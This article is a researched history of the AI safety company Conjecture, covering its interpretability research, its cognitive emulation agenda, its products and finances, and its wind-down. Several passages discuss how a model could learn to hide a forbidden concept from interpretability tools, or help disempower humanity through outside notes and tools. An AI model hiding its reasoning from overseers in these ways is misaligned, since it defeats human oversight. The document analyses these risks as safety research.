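Conjecture's other work in 2022 was less technical. Janus, a pseudonym shared by two staff members, wrote the essay *Simulators*. It argues that a large enough language model is best understood as a simulator, which has no single character of its own but can imitate many characters, or any other process consistent with the text so far. Shimi's incubator, Refine, helped five people develop their own approaches to alignment. Most of them said they had mainly gained a better grasp of the field and its difficulties. Conjecture did not plan another cohort because Refine had not produced the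 radically different ideas it was meant to. The company also published its policy on withholding risky results, which bound all employees. Under the policy, projects were kept separate, so staff might not know what colleagues were working on, and only Leahy had access to everything. By November 2022, no other organisation had publicly adopted a similar policy, though one seemed to have done so privately.

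The company assessed its own work on 23 November 2022, a few weeks before it published the autoencoder results. Leahy and his co-authors wrote that most of its efforts had "not made meaningful progress on the alignment problem". They judged interpretability by whether it let researchers do something they could not do before, and by that standard they called the practical use of polytopes "negligible". They thought the company had spent too many months on *Simulators*, which was popular but had not helped more experienced researchers. Ben Pace, one of the first readers to respond, appreciated that they had distinguished between publishing things they liked and making progress on alignment.

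Their explanation was partly that the company, while seeking grants from the established funders of alignment research, had spent a few months shaping its work so that those funders could follow it. Leahy and his co-authors believed that this had slowed the research and that they had polished the polytope paper too much. They promised shorter projects and quicker publication of "much more imperfect, sometimes even stupid, stuff". They also decided to concentrate on one agenda because funds were limited, although they still thought a wider range of bets gave alignment the best chance. In this account, seeking philanthropic money affected the research before customers or new investors could have had much influence on it.

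The anonymous critics were harsher in *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* (June 2023). They judged most of Conjecture's public research to be worse than the average machine learning conference paper, and thought that even several of its short updates combined would at best meet the lower standard of a workshop. They described *Simulators* and the polytope work as exploratory, with unclear hypotheses and little evidence, some of it apparently cherry-picked. They also complained that the company did not say how confident it was in its claims, and rated two Redwood Research papers as more original and rigorous. They advised Conjecture to set up internal peer review. Leahy and his colleagues thought they had polished too much, but the critics found many of the posts hard to understand and evaluate.

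The company's leaders largely agreed with the critics, accepting in their reply that the output had been weak. The criticism fits *Simulators* well, since it offered no experiments to support its boldest claims, such as the idea that a model imitating a superintelligent character would itself be superintelligent. It is less fair to the polytope paper, which stated its predictions, compared trained with untrained networks and reported that one prediction partly failed. But that paper's evidence was also limited, because the most carefully measured effect was small and the clustering results gave little reason to favour polytopes over directions.

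The critics chose to examine *Simulators*, the polytope work and the withholding policy in detail because Conjecture's leaders had been excited about them in the third quarter of 2022. The sparse autoencoder post came later and was not one of the three.

### What other researchers did with the work

That post was the influential one. After leaving Conjecture, Sharkey supervised a follow-up project, and Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) published the results in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* at the International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the main machine learning conferences. They had a language model write explanations of features, then automatically measured how well each explanation predicted when its feature was active. By this measure, the autoencoder's features were on average easier to interpret than single neurons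 or the directions that other methods found. Huben and colleagues also used the features to locate the parts of a model responsible for a particular task more precisely than other methods could.

Anthropic published a much larger study in October 2023. Its researchers trained autoencoders with up to about 131,000 features on 8 billion sets of activations from a 512-neuron layer of a small language model. Sparse autoencoders then became a standard tool of interpretability research.

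The conference paper shows that the idea could meet the critics' standard, since it was good enough for a major conference, but the original post did not yet meet it. The post lacked comparisons with other methods and results on real language models. Researchers added both in less than a year, and much of the work happened outside the company.

In the later review, the post's author estimated that it sped up this line of research by between 0.1 and 4 months. The low figure is plausible because others were moving in the same direction. Anthropic's researchers had already published the work on superposition that prompted the post, and they described the early reports on sparse autoencoders as independent investigations. The author also argued that the two later teams partly vindicated Conjecture's policy of publishing rough results quickly, because both could build on the method at the same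 time. That is reasonable for this post, but one success among many rough posts does not show that the policy was right overall.

Doubts about sparse autoencoders grew as more people used them. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when features form a hierarchy, as algebra and geometry do under mathematics. A larger dictionary tends to split the broad feature into narrower ones. A feature that seems to mean "starts with the letter S" may then fail to respond to some words that do, because a feature for the particular word responds instead. This is a serious flaw for safety work, because someone who relied on a feature for deception would want it to respond to every case, and could not tell from its name that it missed some.

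*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) applied autoencoders to language models whose parameters were random numbers, so the models had learned nothing. The features scored about as well on automated interpretability as features from trained models, across different model sizes and layers. A high score therefore cannot show that an autoencoder has found something real in a trained model, even if it has. The claim that autoencoder features were more interpretable had rested partly on scores of this type. The polytope experiments had used the same kind of control, but there the untrained network behaved differently from the trained one.

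The reviewer of Conjecture's post thought that sparse autoencoders probably did not find the features that matter most to how a network works. He expected them to divide things too finely, and noted that a list of features does not explain how they interact. The computing power required is also a concern, as it was in 2022. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, argues that autoencoders and similar tools add errors of their own and take a lot of computing power. It proposes going back to singular value decompositions of the weights, which need no extra training.

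Researchers never entirely stopped using singular directions. TransformerLens, a widely used software library for interpretability, includes a tool for extracting them, *SVDInterpreter*, which covers the same types of matrix that Conjecture's researchers had analyzed. *Beyond Components*, a paper at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, used singular directions to separate several independent computations within a single attention head. This later work suggests that Conjecture's 2022 results had identified something worth studying, but it doesn't prove that those results caused the renewed interest, because singular value decomposition is a basic tool of linear algebra. Interest in polytopes has not revived to the same extent.

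Explaining Conjecture's move away from interpretability, Leahy listed it in 2024 among the approaches the company had tried during its months of dead ends. That description fits polytopes, for which the company had found almost no practical use, but fits sparse autoencoders less well. In December 2022, the researchers thought it would probably not take a major research effort to discover why the language model had behaved differently from the artificial data. The possible causes they listed included dictionaries that were too small and training that was too short. About ten weeks later, Conjecture announced cognitive emulation as its main direction. *A small update to the sparse coding interim research report*, published in April 2023, reported more promising results from a tiny language model, though the researchers said they had not had much time for the project since December.

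## The turn to cognitive emulation and how it was meant to work

Conjecture took about eighteen months to commit fully to cognitive emulation (CoEm). In *2 Years*, Leahy (2024) traced the first ideas to late summer 2022 and wrote that they became clearer around the end of that year. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* dates the new research agenda from November 2022, when the company's leaders judged that most of their work had made no meaningful progress on alignment. Conjecture publicly announced CoEm as its new main proposal on 25 February 2023, in *Cognitive Emulation* (2023). By Leahy's account, the company needed another year of incremental work to be certain, and was "all in" by February 2024.

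Conjecture probably made the decision in November 2022. The anonymous critics who gave this date showed the company a draft before publishing, and its reply objected to a great deal but not to the date. If they were right, Conjecture dropped its first agenda about eight months after formally opening. Some interpretability work continued for a while, since the sparse autoencoder results came out in December and a short update in April.

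The two people who wrote *Simulators* as Janus left Conjecture in late 2022. After the turn, many of the interpretability researchers left too, including Lee Sharkey, the lead author of the sparse autoencoder post. The critics, who recorded these departures in June 2023, gave no reasons for them. But the interpretability researchers had an obvious reason to leave, since the company had just dropped their subject, and Sharkey continued the same work elsewhere. Their departure also made the decision hard to reverse, because Conjecture no longer had most of the people who could have gone back to interpretability.

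### Why the company changed its approach

The main reason Conjecture gave for the turn, in *Cognitive Emulation*, was that developers were making AI more capable without learning how it worked. Conjecture used the word "Magic" for any computation that works well for reasons people do not know. Developers can forecast roughly how much a bigger model's prediction error will fall, but they cannot tell from this which abilities the model will gain. People were still discovering new uses and new failures of GPT-3 long after its release. Developers therefore have no way to know when the next model will pass from harmless to dangerous.

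Conjecture wanted to keep AI within the range of human abilities, which people have long experience of managing. Laws and workplace rules assume, for example, that an employee cannot read every document in a company in an hour or make a thousand copies of himself. An AI system with similar limits would fit into existing institutions, and its failures would tend to be familiar. Conjecture claimed only that people know fairly well where human reasoning works and how it goes wrong, not that human minds are safe by nature.

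The company took no credit for these ideas, and named the research organisation Ought and the interpretability researcher Chris Olah among those who had proposed similar ones. The critics thought the ideas resembled process-based supervision, which means judging an AI system by how it reaches a result instead of by the result alone.

Interpretability was also supposed to show people how networks work, but the company gave up on it. Alfour gave a reason on 11 December 2022 in a written discussion with Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Conjecture later published the transcript. Interpretability tools examine the inside of a network, but Alfour expected AI systems to keep notes on the internet, use other programs and work alongside other models. Much of their reasoning would then happen outside any single network, so a researcher could understand every network involved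 and still miss what the whole system was doing. He also worried that if developers trained a model to avoid a forbidden concept, it might learn to represent the concept in a form their tools could not detect.

Christiano thought researchers could study both problems in advance. They could train a weak model against an interpretability method, for example, and see whether the method stopped working. He asked why such changes should appear only when AI was already dangerous. Alfour replied that they might appear somewhat earlier, but not early enough for researchers to study them properly. Christiano also thought Alfour's argument kept deferring the problem. If an AI is hard to align because it will become part of a larger system, and that system is hard to align because it will become part of a still larger one, the argument never gets to the actual difficulty.

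They did agree that a model with even a pencil and paper can reason in ways that the model alone cannot, and that in principle the combination could try to disempower humanity without the model representing that fact internally. Christiano's objections weaken the case for abandoning interpretability, but this shared conclusion is a good reason to pay attention to whole systems. A developer who designs the whole system can decide where it stores its notes, which tools it has and what information its parts exchange. Cognitive emulation makes most sense as an attempt to control these things.

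### Building a system out of small steps

Conjecture used "emulation" to mean reproducing the steps of human reasoning, so that a system would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". Either a neural network or ordinary code could carry out each step. Some researchers had instead hoped to get safe AI by scanning a trusted person's brain and running the copy on a computer. People would trust that copy because they trusted the copying process, without understanding how the copy worked.

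In 2024, Leahy described the method as breaking tasks into primitive building blocks, making each block reliable, and then combining them. Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation*, an undated company page with the same title as the proposal, recommends using language models sparingly and training each one for a specific, predictable task.

Suppose a business wants to pay its suppliers' invoices only when they match its orders. It could give a general-purpose AI agent that instruction, along with the invoices and access to the bank account, and let the agent find its own method. A developer following Conjecture's approach would instead divide the job into roughly the steps a clerk would take.

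| Step | What carries it out | Possible outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Read the order number, total and description on the invoice | Language model | Three fields in a fixed format |
| Find the order | Ordinary code | An order, or nothing |
| Compare the totals | Ordinary code | Equal or unequal |
| Judge whether both descriptions refer to the same goods | Language model | Same, different or unsure |
| Pay the invoice or send it to a person | Ordinary code | One of these two actions |

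The developer would fine-tune each language model, which means training it further on examples of one task. The model that judges descriptions might need thousands of pairs, and another program could generate many of them. Leahy mentioned such synthetic data as part of the method, along with scaffolding, the ordinary code that controls what each model receives and what happens to its answer.

Next, the developer checks each step separately. A programmer can read the few lines of code that compare the totals and be confident that they work. The language models need far more testing, and the tests can cover only a sample of the invoices that will arrive.

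The code then joins the steps and passes only the listed outputs from one to the next. Conjecture said steps could be combined only if they didn't "leak", or have background effects that nobody had accounted for. It compared this to Rust, a programming language that prevents certain memory errors by default and makes programmers label any passage where they switch the protection off, so that anyone looking for such an error knows where to start. In the invoice system, the developer would likewise label the two language models.

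Finally, the system records what went into each step and what came out. If it pays the wrong invoice, an accountant can find in the record, say, that the fourth step treated "monitor stand" and "monitor" as the same product. *Lessons from Connor Leahy* reports that Leahy wanted explanations a person could check against the system's actual process. This is a higher standard than asking a language model to explain itself, because the model's explanation may have little to do with how it reached its answer. The record still would not show why the model in the fourth step confused the two products.

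### Boundedness and control

A system is bounded, in Conjecture's sense, if people understand its limits before they use it. In the invoice example, the limits come from the design. No step can send an email, and the model in the fourth step can give only three answers, regardless of what else it learned in training. Conjecture hoped to know the limits of much more general systems as well, and to be sure that their abilities stayed within the human range. Its proposed test was whether CoEms could replace the humans in any plan that relies on humans without much change in how the plan works. Conjecture thought a developer whose systems failed this test was probably just building a fancier kind of unaligned AI.

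This required separating human reasoning from human motives. Conjecture pointed out that people can put enormous effort into almost any goal, even finishing a video game slightly faster. It expected the same flexibility to come fairly naturally with humanlike reasoning, and thought designers could mostly leave out emotions, values and desires. It offered no evidence for this, although its idea of a capable system that simply does as it is told depends on it.

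Conjecture put control before alignment, the harder problem, partly because it expected that people could use controlled systems to speed up alignment research before anyone built an AI that could not be controlled. It never suggested leaving the controlled systems to work unsupervised.

On its *Our Story* page, Conjecture also compared its approach to that of the Wright brothers, who concentrated on controlling a glider before they turned to the engine. Wilbur Wright had written that if the motor failed on a machine under proper control, the machine would descend slowly rather than fall disastrously. Conjecture saw language models as engines and wanted to build the aeroplane. The comparison explains well why Conjecture wanted to work on control first, but it omits important differences in commercial incentives and in who is at risk. The Wrights' rivals had little use for an aircraft that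 nobody could steer, and it mostly endangered their own pilots. An AI company can sell a powerful model that it does not fully control, and the danger Conjecture had in mind would fall on everyone.

### How reliable each step has to be

Small errors add up quickly when a system depends on many steps. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, and the failures are independent, all n succeed with probability pⁿ.

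| Reliability of each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A chain of a hundred steps that each work 99 per cent of the time will fail more often than it succeeds. For the whole chain to work 99 per cent of the time, each step has to work 99.99 per cent of the time.

The formula is too pessimistic when failures tend to occur together. A badly scanned invoice, for example, may cause several steps to fail at once, which concentrates the errors in fewer jobs. Checking also improves reliability. If a check catches nine out of ten errors, never rejects a correct answer and gives the system one more try, a step that works 99 per cent of the time will work about 99.9 per cent of the time, and a hundred such steps will all succeed about 90 per cent of the time. The same arithmetic applies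 to a general-purpose agent that detects and corrects its own mistakes, so dividing a job into small fixed steps is not the only way to make long tasks reliable.

Leahy claimed much more than this in February 2024. He wrote that Conjecture created systems that could perform the building blocks "with perfect accuracy", and that if a CoEm could do a task once, it could do it any number of times without fault. In exchange, he accepted that a CoEm might be a worse poet than GPT-4. He gave no error rates, test descriptions or measured comparisons with other systems. The company's long technical roadmap, published ten months later, contained no reliability figures either.

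The claim could be true in a narrow sense. Ordinary code gives the same output whenever it receives the same input, and developers can make a language model do nearly the same by always choosing the highest-scoring next token. But the next invoice is a new input, and the model may misread it even if it read the last one correctly.

Testing could not have established perfect accuracy anyway. If a step passes 1,000 varied tests without an error, a developer can be 95 per cent confident only that it fails less than about three times in a thousand. A job made up of 100 steps that each failed that often would succeed only about 74 per cent of the time. To support a figure of 99.99 per cent with the same confidence, the developer would need to run about 30,000 tests of each step without an error. Conjecture may have run large tests privately, but outsiders had no measurements they could examine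 to check its public claim.

### The 2024 roadmap

Leahy and Alfour (2024) gave the fullest public description of the method in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, published on 2 December 2024. The essay also circulated among other researchers as Conjecture's *On Carcinogenic Complexity, Software Senescence and Cognitive Provenance*. Leahy and Alfour used "cognitive software" to mean programs for work that a manager could explain to an intern on a sheet of paper but could not express in ordinary code.

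They complained mainly that developers had no proper way to find and fix faults in such programs. They retold a story by a former Oracle employee, who said the company's database had grown so tangled that changing one line of code meant running millions of tests over several days. Leahy and Alfour argued that Oracle's engineers could at least test a small part of the program in isolation, while someone who changes a language model to fix one problem can only rerun broad evaluations and see what else has broken.

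The roadmap had five phases, which Leahy and Alfour expected to overlap. They began with infrastructure, because their researchers had lost more time to poor software tools than to bad ideas. Their platform, Tactics, let a developer write a small AI program in as little as one line and put it online. CTAC, a programming language built around calls to language models, came next. It was partly modeled on Ltac, a language for constructing mathematical proofs, in which the single word "try" attempts a step and restores the earlier state if the step fails. Leahy and Alfour wanted similarly simple commands for AI programs, such as one that would check a program's recent record and stop it for human inspection if something seemed wrong. They described CTAC as an early proof of concept.

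The third phase involved adding many simple abilities while keeping track of the whole system. Leahy and Alfour's example was Voyager, a research system in which GPT-4 plays Minecraft by writing short programs and builds later programs from earlier ones. The model acts in the game only through these programs, which people can read. Reviewers can therefore check a program before it runs, pause it while it runs or study the record afterwards.

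Voyager also showed how this can go wrong. It wrote some sensible programs, such as one for crafting a chest, but went on to write others with names like "mineCopperOreWithStonePickaxe" and "mineFiveCoalOresV2". If every slight variation gets its own program, reviewers can read each one but cannot understand the huge collection as a whole. Leahy and Alfour recognised this as the key problem of the third phase and hoped to solve it with stricter software engineering, including better debugging tools and measures of program complexity.

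For the fourth phase, Conjecture wanted to control what a language model learns. A developer would teach it one piece of knowledge at a time, check how the model had generalised from it and undo anything unwanted. Ideally the developer would start with an "empty language model", trained on patterns but not on facts. The company could not afford to build one, so its researchers worked on fine-tuning existing models instead, trying to predict what a model would conclude from a given set of facts or instructions.

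Cognitive emulation was the fifth and last phase. Leahy and Alfour imagined, for example, turning the tricks that mathematicians teach each other for finding proofs into reusable software. They wrote that they had already done a fair amount of work on the last two phases, but introduced the fifth as speculation about where the work might lead.

This is hard to reconcile with Leahy's confidence in February. If Conjecture had already had perfect building blocks and known how to combine them, it would hardly have described combining them as an unsolved problem ten months later. The February claim may have been true of a few very simple steps, or Leahy may have been describing what he expected to achieve.

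The emphasis had also changed. Leahy and Alfour still thought humanity was unlikely to survive AI that could replace it, but they devoted much of the essay to low-quality AI-generated content and badly designed software. One reader, who had valued the company's focus on the risk of human extinction, told them the essay had "lost the plot".

### Objections to the design

Dividing a system into steps does not make the language models inside it easier to understand. One early reader of the 2023 proposal, an amateur chess player, pointed out that human skill is opaque too. The reader chose moves mostly by intuition they could not put into words, and thought the chess program AlphaZero played in a similar way. If that is right, a faithful emulation of human chess would depend mainly on Magic.

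Conjecture had conceded in the proposal that much of human intuition counts as Magic and that useful systems would need some of it. The company planned to use as little as possible and keep track of where it was used. In the roadmap, Leahy and Alfour also acknowledged that they could not know everything an already trained model contained, and that reverse engineering one seemed hopeless. Conjecture had some internal tools that examined a network's attention patterns to help explain why a prompt failed, but these helped with debugging and did not establish a model's limits.

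The main safeguard left is to restrict what each part can do with its output. This works well for a model that can answer only "same", "different" or "unsure", but much less well for one that writes code or designs experiments, because harmful code can have the same format as harmless code. Yet Conjecture ultimately wanted its systems to speed up alignment research, which would involve writing code and designing experiments.

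Outsiders could not easily judge how far the company had got with these problems, because it withheld most of the technical details. Conjecture said it did this because most other developers were racing to build the most powerful AI they could. One reader replied that the published text sounded like a wish rather than a research agenda, and others asked for a single concrete line of research. The critics called the project incredibly ambitious and suggested that, if the details really were dangerous, the company could show them to a small group of trusted researchers. When Conjecture complained that they had not engaged with its current direction, they answered that it had published little about it.

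Conjecture was justified in keeping its methods secret, because a way to make language models reliable would be as useful to a reckless developer as to a careful one. But this didn't justify withholding results, since Conjecture could have published error rates on a standard set of tasks without explaining how it achieved them.

Leahy also warned, according to *Lessons from Connor Leahy*, that even a bounded tool could be dangerous if someone removed its limits or put it into an open-ended loop like that of AutoGPT, a program that has a language model set itself tasks and carry them out. He discussed both CoEm and AutoGPT in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?*, a June 2023 podcast interview.

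Greater reliability would make the loop more dangerous. If each step works 99 per cent of the time, an uncorrected loop has an even chance of going wrong within about 69 steps. At 99.99 per cent, that rises to about 6,900 steps. An unreliable agent with a harmful goal will often get stuck before it achieves much, and Conjecture's method, if it worked, would remove that accidental protection.

Other readers doubted that a humanlike system running on a computer would stay within human limits. Many copies, all running faster than people, could resemble a clever civilisation with thousands of years to make plans. Nobody knows the upper limits of human ability either, and people were poor at arithmetic until they had a good way of writing numbers. Another reader thought developers would have great advantages over such a system, since they could edit its internal connections, wipe its memory and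 run it through the same test thousands of times. This is a fair reply, but only if the developers are careful. Conjecture acknowledged that it was not offering a solution to misuse. It hoped to move from certain disaster to a situation in which "it is possible to not blow things up".

Even careful developers might prefer a less restricted system if it could do more. Conjecture admitted that its route to general AI was slower, and compared it unfavourably with the alternative by pointing to chess programs. AlphaZero is stronger than IBM's Deep Blue and in some ways simpler, although Deep Blue took a great deal of specialised human work. A sceptical reader thought CoEm resembled the AI that people had failed to build before deep learning. This reader argued that some other system would probably be the first to help much with alignment, and that dangerous AI might follow before CoEm caught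 up. Another reader would have liked the project much more if Conjecture had announced it seven years earlier. Someone replied that a rival project to sequence the human genome had started nearly seven years late, used a different technology, and finished at about the same time.

One reader lowered their expectations of the company because of the announcement. The reader thought a small organisation does most good by producing things that others can use in their own work, as Conjecture had with its interpretability research, and that CoEm would matter only if the company was extraordinarily successful. The reader predicted well how differently the two agendas could spread. Sparse autoencoders became useful because other researchers could copy and improve them, but Conjecture had withheld what researchers would have needed to do the same with CoEm.

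In 2024, Leahy argued that CoEm could compete because businesses wanted systems that would carry out instructions reliably, and so would choose to buy it over other AI. That is plausible for work like checking invoices, where a limited system that is nearly always right is worth more than a more capable one that sometimes invents an order number. But the advantage lasts only while general-purpose systems are noticeably less reliable, and their developers were working on reliability with far more money. By December 2024, Leahy and Alfour were already complaining that Anthropic had released AI agents that could operate a person's computer.

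A safer design can still win if governments restrict more dangerous ones. One of the first readers had asked whether CoEm would depend on lawmakers banning systems without its safety properties. Leahy and Alfour came close to saying yes in the roadmap. They assumed that humanity would choose not to go straight for superintelligence, and referred readers to *A Narrow Path*, a set of policy proposals, for how that might happen.

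## Products, customers and the end of the company

Conjecture needed paying customers long before any government was likely to restrict its rivals. It tried at least four kinds of product between 2023 and 2025, first for consumers, then for businesses and software developers.

| Product | Intended buyers | Known sales | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalize, a transcription tool (early 2023) | Probably individual users | No figures published | At least 22 in mid-2023 |
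| Custom systems based on cognitive emulation (by February 2024) | Businesses | First customers reported, none named | 20 |
| Tactics, a platform for writing AI programs (December 2024) | Developers and businesses | No figures published | 21 in the 2024 accounts |
| A further product (2025) | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

### Verbalize and the first plan for products

An early recruitment profile, Wellfound's *Conjecture careers*, said the company hoped to make AI safe by doing alignment research, which was then mostly interpretability, and by "developing powerful commercial products to increase productivity". The profile did not explain how productivity software would make AI safer, but presumably sales would pay for research. Conjecture planned to build the products on its own language models and offer them both to its researchers and to "the average consumer". Sharing products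 this way would have saved money if outsiders had wanted the same tools as the researchers.

Conjecture's first product, Verbalize, turned speech into text. It had little to do with interpretability or cognitive emulation, and it entered a difficult market, since OpenAI had released Whisper, a good speech recognition model, for free in September 2022. The anonymous critics estimated in June 2023 that about a third of Conjecture's staff worked on products, which would be about seven people. At the company's 2024 rate of spending, seven people cost about £1.5 million a year. Covering that with a subscription of £10 a month would have required more than 12,000 paying users. The number Verbalize had is unconfirmed, but Leahy left the product out when he listed the company's achievements in February 2024.

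Employees also had a financial interest in the products. Conjecture's profile on Wellfound advertised for a technical product manager in London and offered 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of the company as part of the pay. That stake would be worth $100,000 to $150,000 if the company were valued at $50 million, but would be worthless if the company failed.

The venture capital firm Plural published a short note explaining why Ian Hogarth, one of its investors, had backed Conjecture. Plural predicted that alignment would probably become a key feature of advanced AI because people would prefer safer models, "all else being equal". It also described Conjecture's mission as alignment research, which is evidence against the critics' claim that many of the investors had little interest in alignment, though only for one of them. Plural's prediction assumed that models would otherwise be equal, but a safer model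 usually differs from its competitors in price and ability too.

### Selling reliability to businesses

In February 2024, Leahy dropped the condition and called cognitive emulation "the AI businesses actually want to buy", in contrast to "a quirky brain in a jar with a personality disorder". He wrote that the company was already working with its first enterprise customers and wanted a few more partners who needed very high reliability and control. He did not say who the customers were, what the systems did for them or what they paid.

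Conjecture's *Applications*, an undated sales page, describes the offer more clearly. A dedicated team turned research into tools, showed them to interested businesses and then installed them. A client could have its own programmers use Conjecture's software or ask Conjecture to automate a whole workflow. The company promised that clients' data would stay with them and that they could review every step of the process. Both promises would have appealed to a bank, for example, which has to protect its customers' records and explain its decisions to auditors.

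Custom work of this kind is hard to turn into a large business, because engineers have to divide each new client's work into steps and test them. Suppose three engineers need four months to automate one workflow. Conjecture spent a little over £200,000 per person per year, so those twelve person-months would cost the same amount. If the fee also has to cover one researcher per engineer, the client must pay more than £400,000, or about $500,000.

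That might be a respectable business for a firm of twenty people, but it would disappoint venture investors. If investors want the company to be worth $500 million, and buyers value it at ten times its annual revenue, it needs revenue of $50 million a year. At $500,000 per project, that means a hundred projects a year and a hundred engineers to carry them out, as well as the researchers they support. A grantmaker would have had no reason to ask for growth on that scale.

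Conjecture's revenue is unconfirmed because British law lets small companies leave their profit and loss accounts out of public filings, and Endole lists its turnover as unreported. Judging from the balance sheet, customers probably covered much less than half of the company's costs in 2024. Cash fell by £4.8 million that year, so if customers had covered even half, costs would have been at least £9.6 million, or more than £450,000 for each of its 21 employees. Customers could still have covered half if computing bills were very large or if some of the cash went to repay old debts.

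The company was not owed any payment that would have changed its position. Its assets other than cash, including any money customers owed it, were worth about £1.5 million at the end of 2024. Even if all of that had been unpaid invoices, it would have covered less than four months of the shortfall. The company had also shrunk from 25 employees to 21 between the two sets of accounts, whereas a start-up whose first product is selling well usually hires.

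### Tactics

Developers could use Tactics without help from Conjecture's engineers, which avoided the main problem with custom work. In their December 2024 roadmap, Leahy and Alfour wrote that the company had tried to build AI applications, such as a writing assistant and an internal search engine, but kept getting stuck on databases and logins. Tactics handled both. A developer wrote a short program, and the platform ran it, stored its data and gave it an address where other programs could call it. Leahy and Alfour compared Tactics to Firebase, Google's service for running the parts of apps that users don't see, with language models built in.

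The platform was in alpha, an unfinished version that the company was inviting people to try. Its first tutorials taught readers to make games. On 5 December, Conjecture showed how to copy Infinite Craft, a browser game in which players combine words to produce new ones, and on 13 December it published a guide to writing a text adventure. Games are a friendly introduction for hobbyists, but Leahy had described very different customers in February, ones who needed the highest reliability available.

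Conjecture's *Tactics*, which was addressed to businesses, repeated the offer of custom systems for selected partners almost word for word and called the platform "the foundation of Cognitive Emulation". The roadmap supports a more modest description, because it put Tactics in the first of five phases and cognitive emulation in the last. Customers of Tactics were therefore buying the groundwork, not the finished method. The roadmap's one-line sample program prompts a language model to name a random fluffy mammal and does not check the answer. Businesses could build their own checks on the platform, but they could also do that elsewhere.

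Conjecture's *Our Story* page had advertised its own suite of state-of-the-art models, but Tactics let developers switch between models from different providers. This brought Conjecture closer to renting models from the leading laboratories, which the critics had warned would help fund those laboratories. It also exposed Conjecture to competition from model providers, which could add similar tools to their own services and offer them to far more customers.

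CTAC, the programming language Conjecture offered through the platform, required still more of customers. Leahy and Alfour had good technical reasons for designing a new language, since they could change the interpreter, the program that runs the code, when they wanted a command that existing languages handled badly. But developers would have had to learn an early proof of concept and do without many of the libraries that come with an established language. A business would also have had to trust that a company of about twenty people would survive to maintain it. Fifteen months later, Leahy announced that Conjecture was coming to an end.

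### The change of product in 2025

Leahy and Alfour presented the roadmap as a plan "for 2025 and beyond", but four weeks after they published it, Conjecture had only enough cash for about seven months at that year's rate of spending. It would need more income, new investors or lower costs by the summer. Its most ambitious research, on controlling what a model learns, could not help in time, because Leahy and Alfour did not expect it to reach public products soon. They invited readers to fund the "empty" language model the company could not afford. In the same essay, they compared low-quality AI content to a cancer and joked that its growth sounded like "a great VC investment".

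Conjecture turned to a different product during 2025. Leahy discussed the change in *Conjecture: A Retrospective*, the March 2026 Substack essay announcing that the project was ending, but only a second-hand account of his reasons is available. *Lessons from Connor Leahy*, a blog post that cites the retrospective several times, explains the change in only one sentence, as an example of how funding constraints and commercial competition can redirect a safety agenda. This may be Leahy's own explanation or the blogger's interpretation of events Leahy described.

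The accounts independently support the part about funding. Competition is also plausible, and the two would have reinforced each other, because investors are reluctant to back a small company whose much richer rivals are improving quickly. A third possibility is that cognitive emulation did not work well enough, which would also have left the company with few customers and unconvinced investors. Conjecture never published reliability figures, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the method worked.

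This also makes it hard to tell whether customers agreed with Leahy's 2024 claim. Businesses surely do want AI that follows instructions reliably, and nothing that happened to Conjecture suggests otherwise. But many bought general-purpose models from the large laboratories despite the models' errors, and had employees or ordinary software check the results. For such a business, the alternative to a specially designed system is a general model with checks added, which can also be used for the next task without another four-month project.

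Conjecture's failure to find enough customers is only weak evidence that businesses did not want safe design, because a fair test would have required a finished system, published error rates and a price. It is much stronger evidence against the business plan, which needed reliability to bring in large revenues within two or three years. In 2022 Leahy expected products to be easy to find because AI was advancing so fast, but the same advances kept improving the alternatives to whatever Conjecture built.

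Money may not have been the only reason for ending the project. According to *Lessons from Connor Leahy*, the retrospective also argued that technical progress was not enough, and that societies needed trustworthy institutions that could govern powerful technology. Someone who believes this could reasonably leave a struggling software company for advocacy, as Leahy did when he joined ControlAI. But he had been campaigning since 2023 while running Conjecture, so the belief alone does not explain why he stopped running it in 2026. The 2025 change of product and the earlier cash shortage explain the timing better.

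### The founders' positions and the investors' money

By the end, Leahy was the only founder still a director of the London company. Plural's note listed Black as chief technology officer and Alfour as chief operating officer. Black gave up his directorship on 20 December 2023, eight weeks before Leahy announced that the company was "all in" on cognitive emulation. His reasons are unconfirmed, and he may have kept his job. In the second week of January 2024, the company filed the notice that he had left the board, along with shareholder resolutions and its articles of association, the rules that govern its shares and directors. It may have been reorganising its ownership, since the debt of about £20 million that probably represented investors' money disappeared from its accounts in the same year.

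Alfour stayed until at least December 2024, when he and Leahy published the roadmap. Endole's list of filings goes back to April 2023 and shows no resignation by him, so he either left the London company's board before then or never sat on it. His role in the company's last year is unconfirmed.

The London company was still active at the beginning of 2026, and ending a project does not automatically close the company that ran it. The directors of a solvent company can have it struck off the register, appoint a liquidator to sell its assets, or keep it in existence with no business. It is unconfirmed which of these Leahy chose. The company's accounts for 2025, due by 30 September 2026, should show how much money remained about three months before his announcement.

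Investors probably lost most of what they had put in. When a company closes, shareholders divide what is left after creditors are paid. At the end of 2024, Conjecture's assets exceeded its debts by £4.0 million, or about $5 million. If it had closed then and sold everything at the value in its accounts, investors would have recovered about a fifth of the roughly $25 million they had probably invested, leaving aside anything a parent company held. But it kept operating for more than a year, so unless the 2025 product made money or another company paid for the technology, shareholders would have had less to divide by March 2026, and possibly nothing.

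## From the company's policy work to ControlAI's campaign for a ban

By the time Conjecture ended, Leahy had been urging governments to restrain AI for three years. In March 2023 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, which called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also signed it. Leahy warned about "god-like AI" on CNN that month too. In September he spoke at the House of Lords about the risk of extinction from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can.

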